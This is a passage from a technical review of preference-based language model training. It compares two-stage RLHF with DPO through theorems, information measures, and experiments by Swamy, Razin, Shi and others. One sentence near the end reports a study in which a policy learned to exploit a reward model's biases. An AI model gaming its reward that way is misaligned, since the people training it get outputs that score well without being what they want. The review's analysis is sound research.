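Suppose many raters compared the two responses in the example, and 73% chose the better one. Two-stage training fits a reward gap of 1, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 then gives the better response a probability of 88%. DPO solves for the probability p at which the difference in implicit reward, 0.5 × ln(p/(1 − p)), equals 1, and this is also 88%.

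Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and rewards the policy for its entropy instead, which encourages varied responses. A policy's implicit reward for a response is then just the logarithm of the response's probability. The proof has two steps:

1. Both methods search the same set of reward functions for the one that makes the labels most probable, so they find the same one. The learned reward r̂ is therefore equal to ln π̂, where π̂ is the policy from direct training.
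2. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for r̂ gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂). Since exp(ln π̂) = π̂, reinforcement learning arrives at π̂ as well.

A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows in the same way that two-stage training and DPO produce the same policy. The theorems depend on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
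| Both methods use the same labels and the Bradley–Terry likelihood | They then maximise the same quantity |
| The reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward | They then search the same set |
| Both methods optimise perfectly, including the reinforcement-learning stage | Neither stops short of its best solution |
| Each optimum is unique | Two equally good solutions must then be the same solution |
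| β = 1 | This only simplifies the formulas |
| For DPO: both methods use the same reference policy | The penalty then pulls both towards the same place |
| For DPO: the best of all possible policies, with and without the reference policy, are ones that the model can express | Reinforcement learning can then reach the exact solution |

The proofs hold even when the labels are few, cover the responses poorly, or come from raters who don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as both methods fit that model to the labels. Given 100 misleading labels, the two methods would arrive at the same bad policy.

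The assumption of a unique optimum can fail. No finite reward gap best fits a unanimous vote of 22 to 0, and labels can leave the rewards of unseen responses undetermined. Swamy and colleagues note that the argument also works for sets of optima, so the two methods still share the same set of best solutions, though they could settle on different ones.

They also prove a related result about SPIN, a way to train on demonstrations that treats each demonstration as the chosen response and a response from the current policy as the rejected one. In a simplified version of SPIN, the policy's own responses have no effect on the average training step. Raising the probability of some responses has to lower the probability of others, and these changes cancel out when the responses come from the policy itself. The average step is therefore the same as if the policy were simply trained to copy the demonstrations.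 This theorem requires no assumptions about which functions the models can express.

When the assumptions in the table hold, training an explicit reward model adds a step but leads to the same policy. Two-stage training still did better in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed there.

### The true reward and the price of comparisons

These limits apply to the learned reward r̂, not to the true reward r*. In the example where a label carried 0.16 bits, someone who could look up the true rewards would learn the full 1 bit. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) starts from this difference and examines how much harder it is to learn from preferences than from rewards.

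In this setting, an agent acts in an environment without seeing any rewards, but it can ask a person to compare two of its runs. An interface between the agent and the person keeps a list of every reward function that fits the person's answers so far. When the agent needs a reward for a run, the interface uses each function on the list to calculate the difference in reward between that run and one fixed run. If the results nearly agree, the agent receives that difference as its reward, and the person isn't asked anything. If they disagree, the person compares the two runs many times. The interface then converts the share of wins into a reward difference and removes the functions that don't fit it.

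Wang, Liu and Jin prove that an agent using this interface needs no more experience of the environment than one that sees the rewards directly. The number of comparisons required depends on how complicated the set of possible reward functions is, not on how much experience the agent needs. The proof assumes that this set contains the true reward, that the agent's learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, and that the curve relating reward differences to choices is known and never too flat.

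The number of comparisons can still be large. In the simplest example, the limit on the agent's experience grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, while the limit on comparisons grows with the square of that number.

The flatness of the curve can matter even more, because the limit on comparisons is proportional to 1/α², where α is the curve's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps. For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Increasing the largest possible gap from 3 to 10 therefore multiplies the limit by about a million, if nothing else changes. If raters never make mistakes, the curve is flat on either side of zero, and Wang, Liu and Jin show that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. The same can happen if the curve is unknown, even if it must be one of only two curves.

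So preferences can replace rewards with moderate overhead under favourable conditions, but the missing information comes from the person answering the questions. The interface only skips questions that earlier answers have settled. Ordinary two-stage training fits the reward model before the reinforcement learning starts, and Wang, Liu and Jin warn that without a good existing dataset, collecting suitable runs to compare can be at least as hard as the reinforcement learning.

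### Information that a limited learner can use

The data processing inequality does not account for how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original text for someone with unlimited computing power but is nearly useless to anyone else until someone decrypts it.

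They define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, the ones that a particular learner is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average −log₂ probability of the correct answer Y that any predictor in V can achieve when given X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that aren't given X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

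Suppose raters always choose the longer response to a complicated question and the shorter response to a simple one. Half of the questions are complicated, and the first response is the longer one half of the time, regardless of the question. Knowing both whether the question is complicated and whether the first response is longer is enough to predict the rater's choice perfectly, so together these two facts contain 1 bit of information about the choice. Neither fact predicts anything on its own, so a learner that can only give each fact a weight and add up the results can do no better than guess, and its usable information is zero. Combining the two facts into a single feature, whether the first response has the right length for the question, raises the usable information to 1 bit.

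Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but usable information is a different quantity that doesn't obey it. If the learner can at least match the overall frequency of each answer, its usable information cannot exceed the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the two can differ greatly when a model's internal features encode the answer in a complicated way.

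A reward model might help a policy the way the combined feature helps the simple learner. It would supply a conclusion that the labels and pretrained weights already determine but that direct training fails to reach.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a more recent measure for learners with limited computing time. It uses the shortest description of a dataset that consists of a program that runs within a time limit and the details the program does not predict. The length of the program is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can find in it. The length of the remaining details measures how random the data look to that learner.

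Computation can increase both. Suppose a secure random-number generator stretches 128 random bits into a million. The mutual information between the output and anything else is still at most 128 bits, but to a learner with limited time, the output looks like almost a million random bits. The output contains almost no structure, so the apparent extra information doesn't help with learning.

Finzi and colleagues tested when computation produces structure. They started with random rows of 64 cells, each on or off, updated every row 48 times with a simple rule, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the final row almost perfectly. With another, they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving slowly as they found more structure. The three rules were almost equally simple and used the same amount of computation,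 so computation alone doesn't guarantee that there will be anything useful to learn. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win, so the program needed only computation to improve. Similarly, the second stage of two-stage training can use computation to find responses that score highly on r̂, even if no rater has seen anything like them. But r̂ is only an estimate of what people want, and more computation cannot determine r* where the labels and the pretrained weights leave it undetermined.

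## Experiments that train with and without an explicit reward on the same labels

After proving their equivalence theorems, Swamy and colleagues ran experiments that matched the theorems' assumptions as closely as they could. Two-stage training still did better, and they then tested several possible reasons.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate about 117,000 existing summaries, which gave them a reference policy of each size. They then used about 93,000 human-labelled pairs of summaries in two ways. For direct training, they ran DPO on the pairs. For two-stage training, they fitted an explicit reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same reference policy. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward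 model ranked them. They then ran DPO with the highest-ranked summary as the chosen response and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one, a procedure they call online DPO.

Both methods used DPO with the same settings and the same number of training steps. In many other comparisons, the two-stage method uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the optimiser could explain any difference in results. The researchers spent a long time tuning direct DPO, and it scored well above the figures in earlier papers.

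GPT-4o compared each method's summaries of 600 held-out posts with reference summaries, and online DPO won more often than direct DPO. The lead stayed at roughly 10–12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the labels. Online DPO also improved a policy that direct DPO had already trained, and improved it more than a second pass over the human labels did. This is surprising because the reward model had learned from the same labels as that policy.

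GPT-4o's preferences might overlap with the reward model's. To check, Swamy and colleagues calculated the objective that both methods optimise, which combines how well the policy explains the human labels with its KL divergence from the reference policy. Online DPO improved this too, so direct DPO had not reached the best available policy even as measured by that objective.

Besides their data, the two methods differed in one small way. For online DPO, the researchers multiplied the model's raw outputs by ten before converting them to probabilities. This matched the low temperature at which the model had generated its summaries, a setting that makes it favour its most likely words. The scaling could have changed how strongly each pair affected the policy.

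### Rival explanations

Labels on the policy's own responses might be more useful than labels on other models' responses. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model produces these labels, so they add no information about the raters. This is true, but the policy might still learn more easily from the information in that form, and they did not test this separately.

In another experiment, the human labels covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might make better use of such varied data than policies do. In a maze, for example, a learner can learn the reward just by seeing that raters prefer any route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to learn a policy directly, it needs examples of the right direction in every cell.

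Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing the human labels with a narrower dataset, in which the reference policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. On this data, online DPO from the reference policy only matched direct DPO. A round of online DPO still improved the policy trained with direct DPO, which they take as evidence that varied data is not the explanation. But the first result also fits the idea that on-policy samples are what matters, since online DPO lost its usual lead once direct DPO also trained on the reference policy's own responses.

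Another explanation is that DPO penalises moving away from the reference policy only through the labelled pairs, so the policy may drift on responses that no pair covers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 review, favours a similar explanation. It attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to fitting only the given pairs, whereas two-stage training also learns from the policy's current responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it accounts for the whole gap. In earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and SimPO, a method with no reference policy, did well on several benchmarks.

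They also argue that both of their methods used the same penalty. This argument is weaker, because online DPO applied the penalty to responses that the policy wrote, which, according to the explanation, direct DPO fails to do.

Direct training might also face a harder optimisation problem, with more poor solutions to get stuck in. Since both methods used the same optimiser, only the data could have made the problem easier. The Sudoku idea is that redundant examples do this by reducing the computation needed to find a solution. To test it, Swamy and colleagues also had the policy summarise the posts from the copying stage and the reward model rank those summaries. This nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate. The result weakens the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the original pairs may already have provided all the benefit that redundant examples can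 give.

Finally, explicit reward models might judge unfamiliar responses more accurately. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence for this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They fitted explicit and implicit rewards to the same labels, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

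The difference affected the policies too. After direct training, Lin and colleagues' Gemma policy had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on the policy's own responses to new prompts. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the responses, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward: an explicit reward model, the policy's log probability for a response, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference policy. The explicit model predicted held-out labels best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The same order appeared in best-of-n sampling when n was large. The explicit model was therefore ahead even on familiar kinds of summaries, so better generalisation to unfamiliar kinds describes part of its advantage but does not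 explain where the advantage comes from.

### Learning a simple reward first

Swamy and colleagues' explanation starts with the generation–verification gap. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If summarising is like this, a function that scores summaries can be simpler than a policy that writes the best ones.

This is not enough on its own, because the reward model and the policy were nearly identical networks and could express the same range of functions. By a standard argument in learning theory, the number of labels a learner needs depends on how many functions it has to choose from, so the two would be equally hard to learn. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks tend to find simple functions that fit the data, and need fewer examples to learn them, even when the networks are large enough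 to represent complicated ones. A reward model can then learn a simple reward from the labels, while direct training has to learn a complicated policy from them.

The second stage finds the best policy for the simple reward. Suppose 1,000 simple rewards are plausible and the model can represent a million policies. At most 1,000 of those policies are best for one of those rewards. Two-stage training in effect chooses from these, while direct training chooses from the full million, many of which may fit the labels equally well.

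Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this. If the reward model is chosen from a set of simple rewards, and the second stage finds the exact optimum, the result is the policy that makes the labels most probable, out of all policies that are optimal for a simple reward. The proof also assumes that this policy's implicit reward belongs to the simple set. Direct training could reach the same policy if it searched only the policies that are optimal for a simple reward, but they see no practical way to impose that restriction without learning a reward first.

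On this account, two-stage training adds the assumption that raters' preferences follow a simple rule, and does better when that assumption is roughly right.

One function can be harder to learn than another even when each determines the other. Suppose that a response consists of three digits and raters want them to add up to 15. Scoring a response only requires adding its digits. Of the 73 correct responses, ten start with a 6 and four start with a 0, so a policy that chooses evenly among them must start with a 6 with probability 10/73 and with a 0 with probability 4/73. The policy has to take all the possible endings into account before it writes the first digit.

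A language model faces the same problem with every token. The number that it computes for each possible next token corresponds to

Q(s, a) = ln Σ exp(r(y))

where s is the text so far, a is the next token, and the sum covers every complete response y that begins with s followed by a. Getting from r to Q means solving a reinforcement-learning problem, while getting from Q to the policy only takes an exponential and a division. Since DPO adjusts these Q values directly, Swamy and colleagues conclude that it takes on the full difficulty of learning to generate, even though its formula looks like that of a reward model.

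One experiment tested whether summaries are easier to judge than to write by varying the size of the reward model in best-of-n sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as good as those chosen by one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. These results fit the idea that judging is easier, but noise in the labels could also produce them if it limited all of the reward models equally.

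### Two tasks where the lead disappeared

If the generation–verification gap causes the lead, the lead should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

They first made generation easier by asking for summaries of at most two words. With so few tokens to plan, learning the policy should be about as easy as learning the reward. This task had no human labels, so GPT-4o wrote pairs of two-word summaries and picked the better one in each pair. Online DPO improved the directly trained policy by only about 1 percentage point.

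They then made judging harder by replacing the human labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A reward model can predict this score exactly only if it has learned the reference summary for each post, and a model that has learned the summary can also write it. Online DPO did not improve the policy here. A second pass of direct DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

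Both results match the prediction, and the explanation could easily have failed these tests. But online DPO might have failed to help for other reasons. When a model writes 25 two-word summaries at a low temperature, many may be identical, which leaves few distinct summaries for the reward model to rank. And if a reward model cannot predict ROUGE-L well, because the score depends on a reference text that is not in its input, training on its rankings would not help much whether or not the explanation is correct.

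The explanation also implies that the lead will disappear with unlimited labels, because enough examples would determine the policy directly. The lead did not shrink in these experiments, holding steady at 10–12 points, but the largest dataset had only 93,000 pairs. Swamy and colleagues expect that summarisation would need far more. They also predict a larger lead on tasks that require longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations.

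### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that an implicit reward does not have to do badly where generating good responses is much harder than verifying them. It would do badly there if implicit rewards were less accurate because a policy has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them.

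An implicit reward depends only on the change in a response's probability, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the odds of correct answers by e², or about 7.4, is enough to make their implicit reward 1 higher than that of incorrect ones. The implicit reward then ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the policy still writes a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

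Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard in large networks. They made 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks with ten points each. Every training pair contained a correct route and an incorrect one. They trained an explicit reward model and a policy with an implicit reward, both starting from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

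On the test networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy attempted one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none was correct. A random ordering of ten points matches any particular cycle only once in about 180,000 attempts, so training could have raised the success rate many times over without producing a correct route in this test. Still, the result shows that accurate ranking does not require a policy that can write correct answers.

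### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones because they rely too heavily on the specific tokens in a response. They base this on an analysis of how one training step on a labelled pair changes the score of a new response. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the model's features fixed and let only its final layer change.

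An explicit reward model has only one set of weights in that layer, so a training step raises the score of any new response whose features are more like those of the chosen response than those of the rejected one. After training on "yes" over "no", the model will also score "certainly" above "nope", if its features for "certainly" are close to those for "yes".

A language model's final layer instead has a separate set of weights for every token. If the responses are single tokens, training on "yes" over "no" changes only the weights for those two tokens, so the gap in implicit reward between "certainly" and "nope" stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting, an implicit reward never does better than chance on tokens absent from training, however good the model's features are.

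Longer responses can make things worse than chance. The effect of training on a chosen response is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the chosen response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the features at those two positions, multiplied by

ρ = 1[same token] − p(new token) − p(chosen token) + overlap

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the other's position. The overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two positions, and is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of the token's probabilities in the two positions.

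Suppose the model gives "yes" 50%, "certainly" 40% and "no" 10% in both positions. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen and new responses both contain "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new response contains "certainly" instead, ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so a step that raises the reward of "yes" can lower the reward of a synonym. Synonyms are especially prone to this because each is a likely word in the other's place.

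Razin and colleagues saw this in a small experiment that trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing. They wrote four responses of each kind, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate. Random ranking would be 50% accurate, so the implicit reward was ranking the paraphrases backwards. The models trained on only eight different responses, which made reliance on exact wording unusually likely.

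They then used public datasets and six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This time they kept no features fixed. They trained one set of models on 2,000 labelled pairs of chat responses and another on 1,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
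| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same maths dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Pairs from another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards did better than implicit rewards when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues think this also explains why explicit rewards did better on new chat pairs, which resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. On the second maths dataset, implicit rewards ranked 73.7% of pairs correctly after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths, as though they had learned the wording of the maths solutions instead of what made them correct.

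When the subject changed, implicit rewards did as well as explicit rewards or better. After training on maths, they ranked 74.0% of code pairs correctly, compared with 60.4% for explicit rewards. Reliance on tokens does not explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. The advantage also conflicts with any general claim that explicit rewards handle unfamiliar data better. Explicit rewards nearly always did better in Lin and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the shifts there mostly involved chat and summaries.

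Further experiments narrowed down the cause. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not change the pattern, and neither did averaging the explicit reward's features over all the tokens in a response. Razin and colleagues also asked a language model whether an answer was correct and used its probability of replying "Yes" as the reward. This reward was 66.6% accurate on paraphrased and translated chat pairs, almost the same as the explicit reward. Like the implicit reward, it is based on token probability, but always for the same token, so the wording of the response affects the score mainly through the model's features.

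### Whether the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues use the generation–verification gap to explain both why direct training gives worse policies and why implicit rewards predict labels less well. Razin and colleagues dispute only the second claim, and say the gap may still affect the policies. Their Hamiltonian-cycle result is strong evidence against the second claim, since the implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit one on a task chosen for its large gap. Every response also contained the same ten labels for the graph's points, so relying on particular tokens would have reduced the implicit reward's accuracy very little.

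A second stage of reinforcement learning with the same penalty would not help a policy that can rank answers but not write them, even though such a policy seems to lack only a way to find the answers it already scores highly. In the one-in-a-billion example, the policy that succeeds seven times in a billion is already the best one for a reward gap of 1 with β = 0.5, so exact optimisation would return it unchanged.

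The second stage has to change something else. It could use a weaker penalty, or it could run in rounds, each with the latest policy as its reference. Each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, and the success rate would pass 50% in the eleventh. Swamy and colleagues changed the reference in this way when they ran online DPO on a directly trained policy, so a looser overall penalty may explain some of that gain. It cannot explain the lead of 10–12 points, because the online DPO runs that produced it started from the original reference policy.

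This calculation assumes perfect optimisation. A real second stage learns from samples, so the policy must write a good answer at least occasionally. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) appears to have found such a threshold on school maths problems, where correct answers replace human preferences. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, training on the policy's own attempts did slightly worse than the best method that used a fixed dataset, and took 46 times as much compute. A model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% of the problems when trained on its own attempts, against 54.4% when trained to copy solutions. The paper's explanation for the reversal is that the larger model writes enough correct solutions to learn from.

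Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on tokens could also explain why two-stage training gives better policies. An explicit reward can apply what it learned from the labelled responses to the same ideas in different words. Online DPO then trains the policy on its own wording, where the original labels may have had little effect or even the wrong one. This account also fits the ROUGE-L result, because a reward that generalizes across wordings has no advantage when the task is only to match the exact words.

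Experiments with very short responses could separate the two explanations. When responses are single tokens, Swamy and colleagues expect explicit rewards to have no advantage, while Razin and colleagues prove that explicit rewards can have a large advantage on tokens absent from training. The experiment with two-word summaries doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because thousands of summaries probably reuse many of the same words. Repeating it with test posts whose best summaries need words absent from training would be more informative.

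### Later experiments with larger models

Experiments from 2026 extend these comparisons to newer and larger models, with mixed results. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) comes closest to Swamy and colleagues' task, testing summarisation with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Methods that train on a fixed set of preferences had the highest win rates on the kind of text they were trained on, the opposite of what Swamy and colleagues found. They also lost the most when the kind of text changed, while methods with a reward model were more robust. But robustness did not always mean that training had worked well. For one Llama model, the study reports that reinforcement learning lowered the score on the original kind of text from 59.6 to 44.3, against 59.7 on the new kind.

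Policies trained with DPO can therefore suffer most from a change of domain, even though Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards handled such changes well. These findings are compatible because the first is about the responses a policy writes, while Razin and colleagues tested how it ranks responses that someone else supplies.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compares direct and online DPO and finds that online DPO did worse with an external reward model. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. Swamy and colleagues generated their samples once, before training, which limits such a loop.

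In Wiliński and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better than training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores for Qwen but much worse for Gemma, where DPO's win rate was 54.2%. The two methods learned from different evidence, though, because the scores came from another model.

On the narrower question of ranking, the 2026 evidence is consistent with the earlier studies. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO scored 55.4% accuracy, while an explicit reward model built on a Llama model of the same size scored 64.7%. The two were trained on different data, which could account for some of the difference.

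*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) examines the generation–verification gap by training models on comparisons between their own responses, in areas such as fiction where no program can check the answer. The trained model's win rate against its untrained version was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This suggests that larger models gain more from being able to judge better than they write, but the comparison did not include direct training.

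Small reward models were good enough for Swamy and colleagues' summaries but may not be for harder subjects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own maths answers did not improve the policy. A 32-billion-parameter judge was more useful, but only when trained on the smaller model's own answers. Training it on other models' answers made it more accurate on such answers but did not improve the policy.

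## How limited models and limited data separate the two methods

Swamy and colleagues' proof that two-stage training and DPO produce the same policy assumes that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. In practice the two models can differ a lot. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Even models of the same size may need different numbers of labels to learn their tasks.

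### Unlimited labels and limited models

Shi and colleagues first assume perfect optimisation and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so errors can arise only when a model cannot represent the truth. A reward family is the set of rewards that a reward model can express, and it is adequate if it contains the true reward r*. A policy family is adequate if it contains the best policy for r*. A policy's score is its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

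| Reward family | Policy family | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Adequate | Too weak | Two-stage training wins or ties | It learns r* and then finds the best policy in the family |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO wins or ties | It fits the labels exactly, while two-stage training optimises a wrong reward |
| Too weak | Too weak | It depends | The methods tie if both families express the same rewards, and otherwise either can win |

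A small example produces both unequal results. Responses A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the probability, and β is 0.1. The best possible policy splits nearly all its probability between A and B and scores 0.96, while the reference policy scores 0.67.

Now suppose the policy can only express implicit rewards in which C lies midway between A and B. It can put A above C only by putting B below C. The best policy in this family nearly always writes A (or nearly always B) and scores 0.89. Reinforcement learning on the true reward finds it. DPO instead fits the labels on every pair. Moving A above C improves the fit on that pair but worsens the fit on the pair B and C by more, so DPO returns the reference policy, which scores 0.67, however many labels it has.

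If the same restriction applies to the reward model but not the policy, the result reverses. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so the second stage cannot improve the policy. Two-stage training scores 0.67, while DPO scores 0.96.

When the reward and policy model families are both too limited, an inaccurate reward can help. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model can only score A slightly above C and B slightly below C. Its score for B is wrong, but the reward steers the policy towards A, and the policy scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. In another construction, a more flexible reward model leads to a worse policy than DPO's.

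Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, but they label the policy's own responses using the true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to rank the responses. Even with new labels, online DPO can end up at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO when the policy family is too weak. When the policy and reward families are both too weak but equally expressive, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because its labels concentrate on what the policy actually writes.

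To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak or when both were. The weak reward model was at a further disadvantage because it learned from a fixed dataset, while online DPO used exact choice probabilities calculated from the true reward.

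Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO did so well in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows the true reward behind human labels. Without it, we can't check whether a current system's reward model or policy is adequate, and almost any result fits some row of the table.

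### What a policy has to learn for each token

There is a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of two models of the same size. *From r to Q∗* (2024) showed that DPO in effect fits the Q value of every token, which depends on all the possible endings. Shi and colleagues call this value q* and, with the reference policy included, write the best policy as

π*(token) ∝ π_ref(token) exp(q*(token)/β)

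where all the probabilities depend on the text so far. For the last token of a response, q* is the reward. For an earlier token, it is

q*(token) = β ln Σ π_ref(s) exp(q*(s)/β), summing over every token s that could come next

This is a kind of average over the possible endings, with more weight on endings that the reference policy is likely to generate and on endings with high rewards.

Suppose that an answer to the question about the South African president has a reward of 1 if it contains "Ramaphosa" and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to recognise that word. With β = 0.5, an answer that begins with "Cyril" has a value of almost 1 if the reference policy nearly always continues with "Ramaphosa". If the reference policy follows "President" with "Ramaphosa" half the time and "Zuma" the other half, "President" has a value of 0.72. If it writes "Ramaphosa" only 10% of the time, the value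 drops to 0.25. The raters want the same thing in both cases, but the policy has a different target, and it has a target for every token at every point in every answer.

### A task with two tokens

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which they can calculate the disadvantage of learning this more complicated target. A response consists of two tokens, and each model represents a token with d features and learns a weight for each feature. Only k of the first token's features affect its own reward, where k is much smaller than d. The second token's reward also depends on the first token, through a combination of all d features.

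The reward model scores the finished response, and one of the second token's features already includes this combination, so the model only has to learn the k weights. The policy cannot use the combination this way because its probabilities for the second token must add up to 1 whatever the first token was, so anything that raises the reward of every second token equally cancels out. The policy has to account for that increase in its first-token probabilities, which requires learning all d weights.

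Both models receive the correct weights for the second token and learn the rest from n labels. Shi and colleagues measure the squared error in the reward gaps on the training pairs. Ignoring constant factors, they prove that

reward model's error ≤ √(k ln d / n), and DPO's error ≥ d/n in the worst case

The reward model has the lower limit when n is below d²/(k ln d). With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, of which 50 are relevant, this threshold is about 40,000 labels. At 10,000 labels, the limits are 0.20 for the reward model and 0.41 for DPO. At 100,000, they are 0.064 and 0.041, but the reward model could still be ahead because its error could be far below its upper limit. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that the best achievable error with k relevant features is of order (k/n) ln(d/k). In this example, that is about 19 times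 smaller than d/n for any number of labels.

The guarantee is weaker for the policies themselves. The limit on how far two-stage training falls short of the best score shrinks only as the fourth root of k ln d / n, so in the same example it is below DPO's limit only with fewer than about 8,800 labels. DPO's limit also holds only when the number of labels is at least proportional to d, which leaves a narrow range in which the theorem gives two-stage training the lower limit.

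The result also depends on how developers fit the reward model. Shi and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of each weight, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. Ordinary maximum likelihood, the usual method, only guarantees an error of order d/n, which is also the lower limit on DPO's error. Neural networks may find simple rewards without a penalty, as Swamy and colleagues assume, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

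The extra weights that DPO has to learn contain no information about the raters beyond what is in the reward model. The reward for the second token and the reference policy determine these weights, so they can be calculated without labels. Reinforcement learning in effect does this calculation in the second stage, whereas DPO uses up labels to estimate the weights.

Shi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of reward on real text. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for which response was better and once with labels for which was safer. As the number of labels fell, the explicit reward model began to outperform DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This fits the theory, but DPO's reliance on particular tokens could have had the same effect, and they didn't measure how many features mattered. Results from a model this small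 also don't show how large the difference would be in a current system.

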